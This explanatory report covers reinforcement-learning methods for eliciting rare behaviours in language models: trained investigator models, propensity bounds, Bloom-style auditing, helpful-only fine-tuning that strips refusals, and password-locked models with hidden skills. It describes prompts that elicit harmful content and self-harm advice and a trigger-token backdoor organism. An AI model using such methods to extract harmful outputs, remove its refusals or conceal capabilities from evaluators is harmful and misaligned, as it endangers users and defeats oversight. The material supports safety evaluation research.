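# Eliciting latent behaviours of language models with large-scale reinforcement learning

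## What eliciting a latent behaviour means

Eliciting a latent behaviour means finding the conditions under which a language model does something it hardly ever does in ordinary testing. These conditions may be an unusual prompt or a small amount of further training. Researchers look for such behaviours because a model in public use receives far more numerous and varied prompts than any test contains, so a response too rare to turn up in testing can still reach many people. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own attempts, can be used to search for these conditions, either by training a second model to write the prompts or by training the model under test.

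*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogues unexpected behaviours in six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In one harmless example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English prompt that did not mention Russia or its language. The prompt described an overcrowded lifeboat that would sink unless someone threw one passenger overboard, and asked for a utilitarian analysis with some discussion of virtue ethics. The researchers write that they do not yet have a good explanation for the behaviour.

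A fixed set of test prompts would probably miss this. The set would have to contain the lifeboat question or something close to it, and a test writer has no reason to expect that lifeboats affect the language of the reply. Even the right prompt may not show the behaviour in a single response, because a language model draws each token (a word or a fragment of one) from a probability distribution and so responds differently each time. Some behaviours in the catalogue appear consistently, while others appear in as few as 1% of responses. At 1%, a tester who draws a hundred responses still has about a 37% chance of never seeing the behaviour. The tester also has to check for it, since someone who grades only the moral argument could pass a sound answer without noting that it was in Russian.

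Other behaviours depend even more on context. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) trained a model to reply entirely in French whenever the prompt contains a single hidden trigger token. Sampling more responses to ordinary English prompts would probably not reveal this behaviour, because those prompts don't contain the trigger. A model deliberately trained to have a known behaviour like this is called a *model organism*, and is used to check whether a detection method works.

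### Terms

The *tested model* is the model under investigation. The *elicitation probability* p(x) is the chance that one response sampled from it on prompt x shows the behaviour. A behaviour is *latent* if p(x) is close to zero on ordinary test prompts but is substantial on some other prompts, or becomes substantial after very little training. "Latent" does not imply that the model is concealing anything.

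The definition has to exclude behaviour that the prompt openly requests, since almost any model will write Russian when asked to. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury et al., 2025) points out that a search for effective prompts can settle on "repeat after me" followed by the wanted text, which produces the text but teaches the researcher nothing. Anthropic met a related problem when it searched for kinds of user query that lead a model to violate the principles its developer has set for its character. To pick out the surprising violations, it added a filter model that measures how openly a query asks for bad behaviour.

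A model's *capability* is what it can do when pushed, and its *propensity* is how often it does something unprompted in a stated range of situations. Scale Labs, whose benchmark PropensityBench gives models both safe and dangerous tools in simulated high-stakes settings, calls these "can-do" and "would-do". DeepSeek-V4-Flash can certainly write Russian, so the lifeboat case is interesting only for the model's propensity to switch to it. For a skill such as writing malicious code, capability is often uncertain, because a model that never does it unprompted may still be able to.

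Propensity is the average of p(x) over a distribution of prompts, so a propensity figure means little unless the researcher specifies the distribution. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues) takes this into account by varying 12 features of the environment and measuring how each affects models' unsanctioned behaviour. For scenarios generated by its tool Bloom, Anthropic reports an "elicitation rate", defined as the proportion of rollouts that score at least 7 out of 10 for the presence of the behaviour. This rate is an average over many scenarios, whereas an elicitation probability belongs to a single prompt, so the two can differ greatly. For example, a search that finds one prompt with p(x) = 0.9 establishes almost nothing about the average of p(x).

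The remaining terms come from reinforcement learning. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, in which the model receives an input and produces a response or a sequence of actions. The *policy* is the model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over outputs. The *reward* is a single number that scores the rollout. For some tasks, a short program can compute it. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a request for the sum of all primes below 20. The program extracts the final answer from the response and returns a reward of 1 if that answer is 77 and 0 otherwise.

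Few behaviours that interest safety researchers are as easy to check as whether a reply is in Russian. For the rest, a *judge*, usually another language model, decides whether a response shows the behaviour by applying written criteria called a *rubric*. Chowdhury and colleagues used Gemma 4 31B as their judge and wrote each rubric as a procedure of yes/no questions.

### One step of reinforcement learning

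At its core the training is a short cycle. The policy produces several responses to each of several inputs, the judge or a program scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters so that the better responses become more likely. Then the cycle repeats with the adjusted policy. For one response y to an input x, the adjustment has the form

change in θ ∝ A × ∇ log π(y | x)

where θ stands for the parameters and π(y | x) for the probability that the policy assigns to the response. The gradient term, ∇ log π(y | x), is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that response more likely. A is the *advantage*, a measure of how much better the response did than one would have expected. As Lambert explains, a positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

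The expected reward has to come from somewhere. In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard method, a second network called the critic estimates it. The critic must keep training as the policy changes, as *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) explains in setting out its own method. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, does without the critic. It draws a group of rollouts for the same input and takes their mean reward as the expectation. The number of rollouts in the group is the *group size*. The advantage of rollout i, with reward rᵢ, is then

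Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, so the success is 0.75 above the mean and each failure is 0.25 below it. The variance is (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation gives an advantage of about 1.73 for the success and about −0.58 for each failure. Some software computes the sample variance, which divides by three instead of four, making the standard deviation 0.5 and the advantages 1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) notes that this choice affects the estimate, and its formula includes a small constant to prevent division by zero when all the rewards are equal.

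Every token of the successful response receives the same advantage of 1.73, and the optimiser raises the probability of each one at its position. It lowers the probability of the tokens in the other three responses. GRPO normally limits these changes. Once a token with a positive advantage is more likely than it was under the old policy by more than a set proportion, a clipping rule stops raising its probability further. The rule limits decreases for tokens with a negative advantage in the same way. A separate penalty grows as the policy drifts away from a frozen copy of the starting model, but Lambert observes that many projects on reasoning models now switch this penalty off.

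Dividing by the standard deviation matters for rare behaviours because it gives a lone success in a large group a very large advantage. When a fraction q of a group succeeds, each success gets an advantage of √((1 − q)/q), which is 1.73 for one success in four and about 7.9 for one in 64. Lambert reports that Liu and colleagues propose leaving the division out because it gives extra weight to inputs on which nearly all the responses succeed or nearly all fail. He adds that without the division, the model learns less from inputs where only a few responses succeed. Those inputs matter most when looking for a rare behaviour, so the case for keeping the division looks stronger here than in ordinary training.

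If no rollout in the group succeeds, there is nothing to amplify. Four rewards of 0 have a mean of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the group contributes nothing to the step. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) documents this in a run over 64,000 prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt at each step, where the model gave no correct response to many of the hard prompts over a long stretch of training. If a behaviour has a 1% chance of appearing in any one rollout, it will be absent from about 92% of groups of eight and about 53% of groups of 64. This is a large part of why eliciting latent behaviours takes so many rollouts.

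### Training an investigator, or training the tested model

The same arithmetic applies whichever model is the policy. Take the lifeboat case again, with a reward of 1 for a reply in Russian. (Chowdhury and colleagues did not report using reinforcement learning to find it. They evolved prompts towards a behaviour with access to the model's internals, and separately generated and tested prompts in bulk without that access.)

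The policy can be an *investigator model*, a second model that writes inputs for the tested model. It receives a description of the behaviour and writes, for example, four different prompts. The tested model, with its parameters frozen, responds to each, and the judge scores the responses. If only the lifeboat prompt gets a Russian reply, that prompt has the advantage of 1.73, and the update makes the investigator more likely to write similar prompts. The policy can instead be the tested model. If it receives the lifeboat prompt four times and replies in Russian once, the update makes it more likely to answer that prompt in Russian.

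Li and colleagues trained investigators, mostly against a frozen Llama-3.1 8B. In one version of their task, the goal is an exact piece of text, and the reward for a prompt is the log probability that the tested model would continue the prompt with that text. For example, "The quick brown fox jumps" scores well as a prompt for "over the lazy dog". A prompt that makes the text slightly more likely gets a slightly higher reward, even if the tested model would almost never produce the text in practice. In the other version, the goal is a rubric, and a verifier model estimates how well the tested model's response meets the criteria. The researchers used Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on preferences between pairs of prompts instead of GRPO's group averages, but the loop of proposing, scoring and reinforcing is the same. They also trained one investigator across many goals, so much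 of the search computation happens during training and a new goal does not need a new search from scratch.

A talk on this line of work, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, describes an investigator that learned to write as an anxious and depressed user seeking advice. The tested model, a version of Qwen, advised the user to injure themselves. The speaker adds that the reward was sparse for behaviours this rare. This is the same problem as the all-zero group.

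The word "investigator" also has a looser use. In *AuditBench* (2026), a test of methods for finding hidden behaviours, the investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5 working as an agent with tools. It follows instructions, and its parameters do not change.

Training an investigator produces prompts that anyone with access to the same version of the tested model can check. They can send a prompt to the unmodified model a few hundred times and count how often the behaviour appears, without using the investigator or trusting the people who trained it.

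Training the tested model changes it. Lambert describes this kind of training as taking behaviours that work only sparingly in the original model and making them robust. The quantum field theory project is an example, in which small models were rewarded for correct answers in physics. Such training can provide evidence about capability that prompting often cannot. A model that fails a test may lack the skill, or may have it and seldom use it, and rewarding success strongly encourages the model to use any skill it has. But the final score measures the new model, and separate evidence is needed to show whether the training revealed a behaviour already in the original or added it.

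The choice also depends on access. The table gives the least that each kind of question requires from the tested model.

| Question | What to train | Access to the tested model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which natural prompts bring out a behaviour that a rubric describes? | An investigator | Text only | Prompts, with a rate for each |
| Which prompts make one exact text more likely, even if it stays rare? | An investigator | Output probabilities | Prompts, with a graded score for each |
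| Can the model do this if training rewards it for doing so? | The tested model | Fine-tuning with a custom reward, or the weights | A changed model and a record of its progress |
| How does the trained model differ internally from the original? | The tested model | Weights | Two models to compare |

Text-only access allows more than plain conversation. One AuditBench tool that needs only sampling lets the tester write the start of the tested model's reply for the model to continue, and another samples text in the role of the user. Tools that read or alter the network's internal activations need the weights. The output probabilities required in the table are those of text the tester supplies, so an interface that reports probabilities only for text the model has just generated is not enough.

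Fine-tuning access can also fall short of what reinforcement learning needs. According to Lambert, standard fine-tuning services generally take prompts paired with completions and train the model to match the completions, so the tester cannot supply a reward. A tester can partly work around this by sampling responses, keeping those the judge accepts and submitting them as training examples. This makes the successes more likely but gives no negative advantage to the failures, and the tester has to sample new responses from the updated model before each new round.

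## Training an investigator model to find prompts

An investigator model is given a response, or a description of one, and has to write a prompt that elicits it from the tested model. Trying prompts at random would not work because there are too many. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows more than 10⁶⁵⁰ prompts of 128 tokens, the maximum length Li and colleagues allowed. They trained the investigator in three stages. It first learns from examples to write prompts on the right subject. It then learns from comparisons between its own prompts which ones work better. The last stage repeats this training several times, penalizing the kinds of prompt that earlier rounds found.

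### The objective

In the simpler version of the task, the goal is an exact text y. Let π(x | y) be the probability that the investigator writes prompt x when its goal is y, and let P be the probabilities that the tested model assigns to text. The training tries to maximise the average of

log P(y | x) − β₁ log π(x | y) + β₂ log P(x)

over many goals and over the prompts the investigator writes for them.

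The first term is the reward already described. The second rewards diversity. Its average is the *entropy* of the investigator, which is high when the investigator spreads its probability over many prompts instead of always writing the same one. The third term rewards fluency. P(x) is the probability that the tested model would write the prompt as ordinary text, so gibberish scores badly. Li and colleagues added this term because earlier automatic methods often found gibberish prompts, which are easy to detect and defend against. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much diversity and fluency count.

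An invented example shows what the diversity term does. Suppose only two prompts could lead to "over the lazy dog", and they are equally fluent. One is an instruction to repeat the phrase, which succeeds with probability 0.9. The other is "The quick brown fox jumps", which succeeds with probability 0.8. If β₁ is zero, the best investigator always writes the first prompt, although it is only slightly better. If β₁ is positive, the best investigator chooses each prompt in proportion to its success probability raised to the power 1/β₁. It writes the first prompt about 76% of the time at β₁ = 0.1 and about 55% of the time at β₁ = 0.6.

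When both weights equal 1, the ideal investigator would sample from the posterior distribution over prompts given the response y. This means that if the tested model generated text endlessly and someone collected every passage in which y appeared, the investigator would produce the openings of those passages in the same proportions.

### Starting from reversed pairs

A new investigator cannot predict which prompts will produce which responses, but training examples are easy to make. The researchers take a prompt from a dataset, record the tested model's response, and swap the two, so that the response becomes the input and the prompt becomes the answer to predict. Every prompt in the dataset yields a correct example because the tested model gave that response.

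For one experiment, Li and colleagues made a million such pairs from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. They gave Llama-3.1 8B the first 64 tokens of each passage and recorded its continuation, always taking the most likely next token. For the chat experiments, they used WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.

An investigator trained only on these pairs writes prompts on the right subject. If the goal is a passage about teaching strategies, for example, the prompt tends to be about education. But these prompts seldom produce the exact passage, and the supervised training includes no feedback on how close they came.

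### Preference training and the collapse onto repetition

The second stage supplies that information. In the FineWeb experiment, the investigator writes five prompts for each of 25,000 goal texts. The researchers compute log P(y | x) for each prompt and form pairs, in which the prompt with the higher value is the winner x_w and the other the loser x_l. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then adjusts the investigator to increase

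log σ( β log [π(x_w | y) / π_ref(x_w | y)] − β log [π(x_l | y) / π_ref(x_l | y)] )

π_ref is a frozen copy of the investigator from before the update, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start, the investigator and its copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and σ gives 0.5. The expression grows as the winner becomes more likely and the loser less likely. The weight β controls how far the investigator moves from the copy. In the longer runs, the researchers repeat the cycle with new prompts from the updated investigator.

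This often led the investigator to settle on a single strategy. For the goal "most inexhaustible source of magic", it wrote "repeat after me" followed by the phrase. Language models strongly tend to repeat text in their prompt, so it is hard to find a prompt that works better.

The form of the training data probably makes the problem worse. Each pair records which prompt won but not by how much, so a win for a prompt with a success probability of 0.9 counts the same against one with 0.8 as against one with 0.001. A strategy with a small lead therefore wins most of its comparisons. If the next cycle starts from the updated investigator, most of the new candidates already ask for repetition, so other strategies rarely appear in the comparisons. Li and colleagues also found that running too many cycles could make performance fall sharply, with the investigator writing gibberish. They think this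 happens because the training prompts have lost their variety.

### Penalising strategies already found

DPO has one weight, β, where the objective has two, so asking for more diversity also means asking for more fluency. The third stage separates them with a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a method from the 1950s that improves a mixture by repeatedly finding the most useful thing to add to it. Here the mixture consists of investigators. Each round trains a new one with the reward

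log P(y | x) − λ log π̄(x | y)

where π̄ is the average of the investigators from earlier rounds and λ = β₁ − β₂. If the earlier investigators would readily have written a prompt, log π̄ is close to zero and the prompt earns almost no bonus. If they would hardly ever have written it, log π̄ is a large negative number and the bonus is large.

If λ is 0.5, a repetition prompt with a nearly perfect log P(y | x) of −0.1, to which the earlier investigators gave a log probability of −10, now has a reward of −0.1 + 5 = 4.9. A less effective prompt has log P(y | x) = −5, but the earlier investigators gave it a log probability of only −60, so its reward is much higher, at −5 + 30 = 25. After the round, the new investigator is added to the average, so the next round penalises its strategy as well.

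The prompts for a passage about the red panda show the effect. After ordinary DPO, the investigator wrote out most of the passage, and the tested model only had to copy it. The second round produced a fact sheet with the animal's common names, size and weight. The third produced something like a news item about a scientific study. The item broke off partway through the animal's measurements, where the goal text begins.

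Li and colleagues report the figures below for the FineWeb goals. The first two columns give log probabilities, so values closer to zero are better. The second column uses only the best of several prompts for each goal.

| Investigator | Average prompt | Best prompt | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Round 1 (DPO) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
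| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All four rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

DPO improved the average prompt but more than halved the entropy. The second round raised the entropy but made the average prompt worse, because the investigator had to give up the most effective strategy. The combined investigator had a worse average than DPO alone but the best result when it could try several prompts, which is what matters in a search. Rounds after about the fourth brought little improvement.

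However, entropy measures variety of wording, and different wordings can carry the same idea. In another test, the tested model had to produce harmful sentences word for word. The combined investigator's entropy was 3.416, compared with 0.107 for DPO alone. Yet in the examples that Li and colleagues print from all four rounds, the prompt contains the goal sentence and asks the model to repeat it, so the penalty changed how the request was phrased but did not remove it.

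The penalty also fails if the earlier investigator has collapsed too far, because it then assigns high probability to only a very narrow set of prompts, and a slightly reworded prompt can avoid the penalty. In these runs, each round had 15 cycles of DPO, and the researchers computed the penalty from the investigator after its second cycle. By then it usually used the same strategy as the final version but with more varied wording.

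### From exact text to rubrics

Most behaviours can't be specified as an exact text, so Li and colleagues use a rubric, such as "does the response support the claim that bulls are angered by the colour red?" They first train one model to write responses that satisfy the rubric, rewarded by a verifier model that reads each response. A second model then learns to write a prompt for each of those responses, using the training described above.

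The researchers had first tried to train prompts directly on the verifier's score. On a test with rubrics built from ordinary chat data, this gave an average score of −1.13, no better than supervised training alone. The two-stage version reached −0.70, slightly better than the −0.77 of the original prompts used to derive the rubrics. A plausible reason is that a specific response gives the second model a target it can approach gradually, whereas the verifier's score may hardly change until the tested model does something close to what the rubric describes.

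The rubrics covered two families of behaviour. The first was false beliefs from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. For the example about bulls, the investigator asked what visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the animal, without stating the misconception. The tested model replied that the colour of the cape stimulates the bull's instinct to attack. The second family was responses that suggest a personality disorder, with descriptions from a psychiatric manual.

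With 25 prompts for each rubric, the full method elicited 85.2% of the false beliefs and 80.7% of the disordered behaviours. Supervised training alone reached 81.7% and 75.5%, so the later stages added only 3.5 and 5.2 percentage points. A rubric counts as a success if at least one of its 25 prompts works. If every prompt had the same independent chance of working, a chance of about 7% would be enough to reach 85%.

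### Results by tested model

Li and colleagues compared models on two sets from AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful content: the sentences mentioned above and 50 requests that a model should refuse. They trained investigators only against Llama-3.1 8B, then tried the resulting prompts on other models. Each figure is the proportion of goals for which at least one of 25 prompts succeeded.

| Tested model | Requests | Exact sentences | Requests, with synthetic starting data |
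|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3 70B-Turbo | 98% | 75.8% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, prompt in the system message | 28% | 10.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, prompt in the user message | 16% | 9.4% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26% | 11.9% | 0% |

All these models date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to how often such prompts would work on the models of late 2026. They are more useful as evidence about transfer. Prompts found on a small Llama model worked well on a larger Llama model but much less well on other models, so a researcher who wants to examine a different model will probably need to train an investigator against it.

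The last column repeats the test on requests with an investigator that learned its first prompts from UltraChat instead of WildChat. UltraChat's conversations are machine-written, while WildChat contains messages from real users, some of whom were trying to get round a model's restrictions. The investigator trained without WildChat still succeeded on every request against the model it trained on, but its success rate on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to almost zero. Much of the transfer to those two models may therefore have come from techniques that people had already invented.

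Preference training helped by far the most on the exact sentences, raising success on Llama-3.1 8B from 2.6% to 98.8%. The prompts mostly asked for the sentence outright, so this figure measures how readily the model repeats text and is not evidence of latent behaviour. The rubric results are better evidence about latent behaviour, but the supervised stage had left little room for preference training to improve them. Neither test shows how the method would perform on a behaviour that is both rare and described only by a rubric.

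### Why a rare behaviour gives almost no reward

The elicitation probability p(x) of such a behaviour is the sum of P(y | x) over every response y that satisfies the rubric, and there are far too many of these responses to list. Estimating p(x) by sampling responses and counting successes works poorly when the behaviour is rare. If p(x) is 8 × 10⁻⁷, a thousand responses have only about a 0.08% chance of containing a success. For a prompt ten times as likely to elicit the behaviour, the chance is still only about 0.8%. The investigator would almost always receive a reward of zero for both prompts, so it would have no evidence that the second is better.

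In June 2025, Transluce, a non-profit research lab where several of Li's co-authors work, published a method for addressing this problem called the *propensity bound*, or PRBO. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce explains that the lab samples from a separate *proposal model* to obtain a smoother reward, and that this reward is a mathematical lower bound. The proposal model produces the rare response often, so the investigator no longer has to wait for the tested model to show the behaviour. The tested model's probabilities give the likelihood that it would have produced each of these responses itself.

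The standard bound of this kind takes three lines to derive. Let B be the set of responses that show the behaviour, and let q(y | x) be the proposal model's probability of writing y, where q writes only responses in B. Multiplying and dividing by q gives

p(x) = Σ P(y | x) = Σ q(y | x) × [P(y | x) / q(y | x)]

with both sums running over B. The right-hand side is the average of P/q over responses drawn from the proposal model. Because the logarithm is a concave function, the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, which is Jensen's inequality. Therefore

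log p(x) ≥ average under q of [log P(y | x) − log q(y | x)]

Everything on the right can be computed from samples of q, as long as both models report the probability of a given text.

Suppose only two responses show the behaviour, with probabilities 6 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁷ under the tested model, and the proposal model writes each half the time. The ratios P/q are 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ and 4 × 10⁻⁷. Averaging their logarithms and exponentiating the result gives about 6.9 × 10⁻⁷, a little below the true total of 8 × 10⁻⁷.

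How close the bound is to the true probability depends on the proposal model. If it wrote the two responses in the proportion three to one, as the tested model does when it shows the behaviour, both ratios would be 8 × 10⁻⁷ and the bound would be exact. If it wrote the first response 1% of the time and the second 99%, the bound would drop to about 2.1 × 10⁻⁷. Responses that the proposal model never writes add nothing to the bound, however likely they are under the tested model. A low bound can therefore mean that the behaviour is rare or that the proposal model seldom writes the responses in which the tested model usually shows it.

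The result can also be too high, because the bound fails if the proposal model writes responses that don't show the behaviour. Suppose that half its responses are an ordinary reply with probability 0.9 under the tested model, and the other half are the rare response with probability 6 × 10⁻⁷. The same formula then gives about 0.0015, nearly two thousand times the true value of 8 × 10⁻⁷. A judge has to remove the ordinary replies, and the researcher then has to multiply the result by the fraction of responses the judge accepted, because q also gave probability to the rejected ones. Even then, a finite sample gives only an estimate of the bound, which can exceed the true value by chance. In the first example, a single draw could give 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.

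One could also average the ratios themselves instead of their logarithms. This is importance sampling, and it gives the correct probability on average. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares it with other methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs, in a simplified setting with a single output token. For long responses, though, a few draws with very large ratios can dominate the average, so most estimates are far too low and a few are far too high. The average of the logarithms varies less, which matters more in a training reward than getting the exact probability.

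Suppose the investigator writes four prompts, and one makes both rare responses ten times as likely as the other three do. Counting successes would almost certainly score all four prompts zero. The bound is 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ for three of the prompts and 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ for the fourth. If the training uses GRPO with the logarithms of these bounds as rewards, the fourth prompt gets an advantage of about 1.73, the same as if it alone had succeeded. The investigator can then improve step by step while the behaviour is still too rare to appear in a sample.

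According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a page that introduces research organisations to job-seekers, Transluce's bound covers both how often and how much the responses meet a criterion. It therefore applies to graded scores as well as to the yes-or-no case derived here. Transluce used reinforcement learning to train investigators to write realistic prompts for Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. These investigators found previously unknown behaviours, including the advice to self-injure described earlier. The method can therefore find unknown behaviour in large models, though these models are now well over a year old. Schwettmann adds that we can't tell from the prompts how likely such situations are in real use.

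A proposal model can help repair a model as well as test it. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a term with learned proposals to ordinary reinforcement learning to make undesired outputs less likely. The difficulty is similar, since training can't reduce the probability of a response that it never samples.

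### Search without training

An investigator doesn't have to be trained. In *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a researcher describes a behaviour, and existing language models invent scenarios, hold conversations with the tested model and score the transcripts. Nothing in this process adapts to the tested model, so the process misses any behaviour that the scenarios fail to bring out.

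BLOOM-WILT (2026) adds adaptation without changing any model's parameters. After each round, the method shows the auditor model some of its earlier conversations and their scores, and instructs it to revise its opening message and strategy, which an investigator model would learn to do through training. The method also changes how the tested model generates each token, by combining the model's normal probabilities with its probabilities under a hidden instruction to show the behaviour. It excludes tokens that are too unlikely under the unmodified model.

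Its developers report that it beat plain Bloom in 30 of 32 combinations of four small models and eight behaviours. In the most striking case, encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5-4B, the average score rose from 51% to 100%. These percentages are a judge's ratings on a ten-point scale, so 51% means an average of about 5 out of 10, not that half the responses showed the behaviour.

A single attempt per scenario scored 23.5%, and keeping the best of several attempts, with no adaptation, scored 51.0%. Letting the auditor revise its messages scored 66.2% alone, with the same amount of computation. Changing the tested model's sampling scored 99.5% without any revision of the messages.

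Only the 66.2% is comparable with an investigator's results, because in that case the tested model responded normally. The altered sampling produces replies that the unmodified model could give, but it does not show how often the model would give them. The developers point out that the tokens in these replies had, on average, a fairly high probability under the unmodified model. But a whole reply can depend on a few unlikely tokens. The least likely tokens in this test had a probability of about 1.2%, and two in a row would occur about once in 7,000 attempts.

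Goodfire's *model diff amplification* also changes the model's output. It compares a model's next-token scores before and after the last phase of training and amplifies the difference, so that rare side effects of that phase appear more often. This requires access to both versions of the model, but no investigator or description of what to look for.

Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, argue that optimising individual prompts tends to produce strings that real users are unlikely to write. They search instead for categories of query that are broad enough to occur in real use but narrow enough to bring out the failure reliably. The fluency term in Li's objective only partly meets this criticism, because a prompt can read like natural text and still describe a situation that no user will ever be in.

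### When training an investigator is worth the cost

Training an investigator is worthwhile mainly when there are many behaviours to check, because it takes a lot of compute once and little for each new behaviour afterwards. In the FineWeb experiment, the tested model first had to write a million continuations. Four rounds with five prompts for each of 25,000 goals then required another 500,000 evaluations. A standard run of Bloom in the BLOOM-WILT tests, with 100 scenarios, three turns and eight rounds, needs 2,400 responses for one behaviour and took about 50 minutes on two workstation graphics cards. One training run therefore uses the tested model about as much as a search for 600 behaviours. The comparison is rough, because scoring an existing text takes less compute than generating a new one, and the count leaves out the compute needed to update the investigator. But it suggests that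 a team with ten behaviours to check should begin with a search that needs no training.

Li's tests had 3,600 goals for false beliefs and 3,804 for disordered behaviour, and a trained investigator is much easier to justify at that scale. Every experiment ran on a single machine with eight data-centre graphics cards, which is modest by current standards. A smaller investigator can reduce the computation further. One with a billion parameters, trained against Llama-3.1 8B, matched the eight-billion-parameter version on exact sentences, but it succeeded on 84% of the requests, compared with 100% for the larger one.

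The other reason to train an investigator is that some behaviours are rare. An untrained auditor can revise its strategy only if some transcripts score better than others, and when a behaviour has a probability of one in a million, nearly all transcripts will score the same. A trained investigator with a proposal model can still make progress. However, the researcher must be able to obtain the tested model's probabilities for text of their choosing, and must have a rubric precise enough that the investigator can't learn, over thousands of attempts, to satisfy it without eliciting the behaviour.

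However, investigators transfer weakly between model families, so each new tested model may require more training. *RLPE* (2026) suggests a way to reduce this. It trains an "advisor" to write prompts that improve another model's performance on a task. The advisor first reads a batch of that model's scored answers and has to infer what the model gets wrong. Li's investigators receive only the goal, so any information they have about the tested model is fixed in their parameters. An investigator that read sample responses first might adapt to a new model without retraining, but *RLPE* aims to improve task performance and does not test this on hidden behaviours.

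In 2026, Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce found more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour and didn't report using a trained investigator. This doesn't show that a trained investigator would have done worse. The BLOOM-WILT tests don't show which approach works better either, because none of the methods they compared using equal amounts of computation was a trained investigator.

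## Training the tested model itself

An investigator leaves the tested model unchanged, so its results can't show what the model would do after further training. That question is often more important for a model whose weights are public, because anyone with enough hardware can retrain it and the developer can't withdraw it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of open-weight models usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, although a determined attacker would probably alter that version first.

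The evaluator retrains the model and measures what it can then do, to estimate the highest score that any training within a given budget could reach. A single run gives only a lower bound, because better data, a longer run or better tools might have raised the score. The result also depends on the assumed budget. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

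Whether the training reveals a skill or teaches it makes little difference for this purpose, because the attacker ends up with the skill either way. It does matter when the evaluator wants to know whether the original model could already do the task. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model *possesses* a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the capability itself. In their example, a prompt can ask a model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it can't include a French dictionary. A capability the model possesses is *hidden* from an evaluator who doesn't know any prompt that works.

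### The procedure

The evaluator first needs tasks whose answers a program can check. Security researchers practise on "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a test system to recover a hidden piece of text, and a program checks the player's answer against that text. In other hazardous fields, the evaluator usually has to use harmless tasks that require similar skills.

The tasks are then divided into separate sets. For their cybersecurity tests, Wallace and colleagues trained on 264 challenges, most of them at high-school or university level. They used a public benchmark, Cybench, to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final measurement. If they had chosen the stopping point with the highest score on the professional set, luck would have inflated the final result. Their model could also browse the web, where people publish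 solutions to these challenges, so they blocked every site they could find that had solutions.

The evaluator next measures the model before training, giving it good prompts, the same tools and as much time to reason as the trained version will have. Otherwise, the evaluator may credit training with a gain that a better prompt would have produced. Refusals need separate treatment, because a model that refused before training could score higher afterwards through greater willingness to answer, greater skill or both. For example, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on one set of long biology questions because it refused to answer.

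Wallace and colleagues separated willingness from skill by training a version of the model that does not refuse, which developers call a *helpful-only* model. They used reinforcement learning that rewarded complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. The change in performance from the released version to the helpful-only version mostly reflects willingness, and any further gain from training on the subject mostly reflects skill.

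During the main training run, the evaluator tests the model at intervals on tasks outside the training set. If the training reward rises but these scores don't, the model is probably memorising the tasks or exploiting a weakness in the checker. If neither rises, the model may lack the skill, or it may never have produced a success for the training to reinforce. If the scores are still rising when the budget runs out, a longer run would probably have raised them further.

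The last step is to give a control model the same training, and the choice of control depends on the question. The evaluator trains existing open models to find out how much a new open-weight release adds to what attackers already have. Finding out whether the tested model had a hidden skill requires a similar model that is known to lack it.

A control matters because training can raise a score for reasons unrelated to the content of the examples. Greenblatt and colleagues tried to recover a hidden skill by training on answers from a much weaker model, which should not have helped. Scores still rose slightly on two of their four tasks.

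### Password-locked models

To test whether training reliably recovers hidden capabilities, researchers need model organisms with a known hidden skill. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by hiding a skill behind a password. They trained a copy of a strong model to answer as the original would when the prompt begins and ends with the password, and as a much weaker model would otherwise.

The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the examples that called for a weak answer, the researchers replaced the password with another phrase, such as "Swordfish are the best fish." This presumably taught the model to respond to the password itself rather than to any added sentence.

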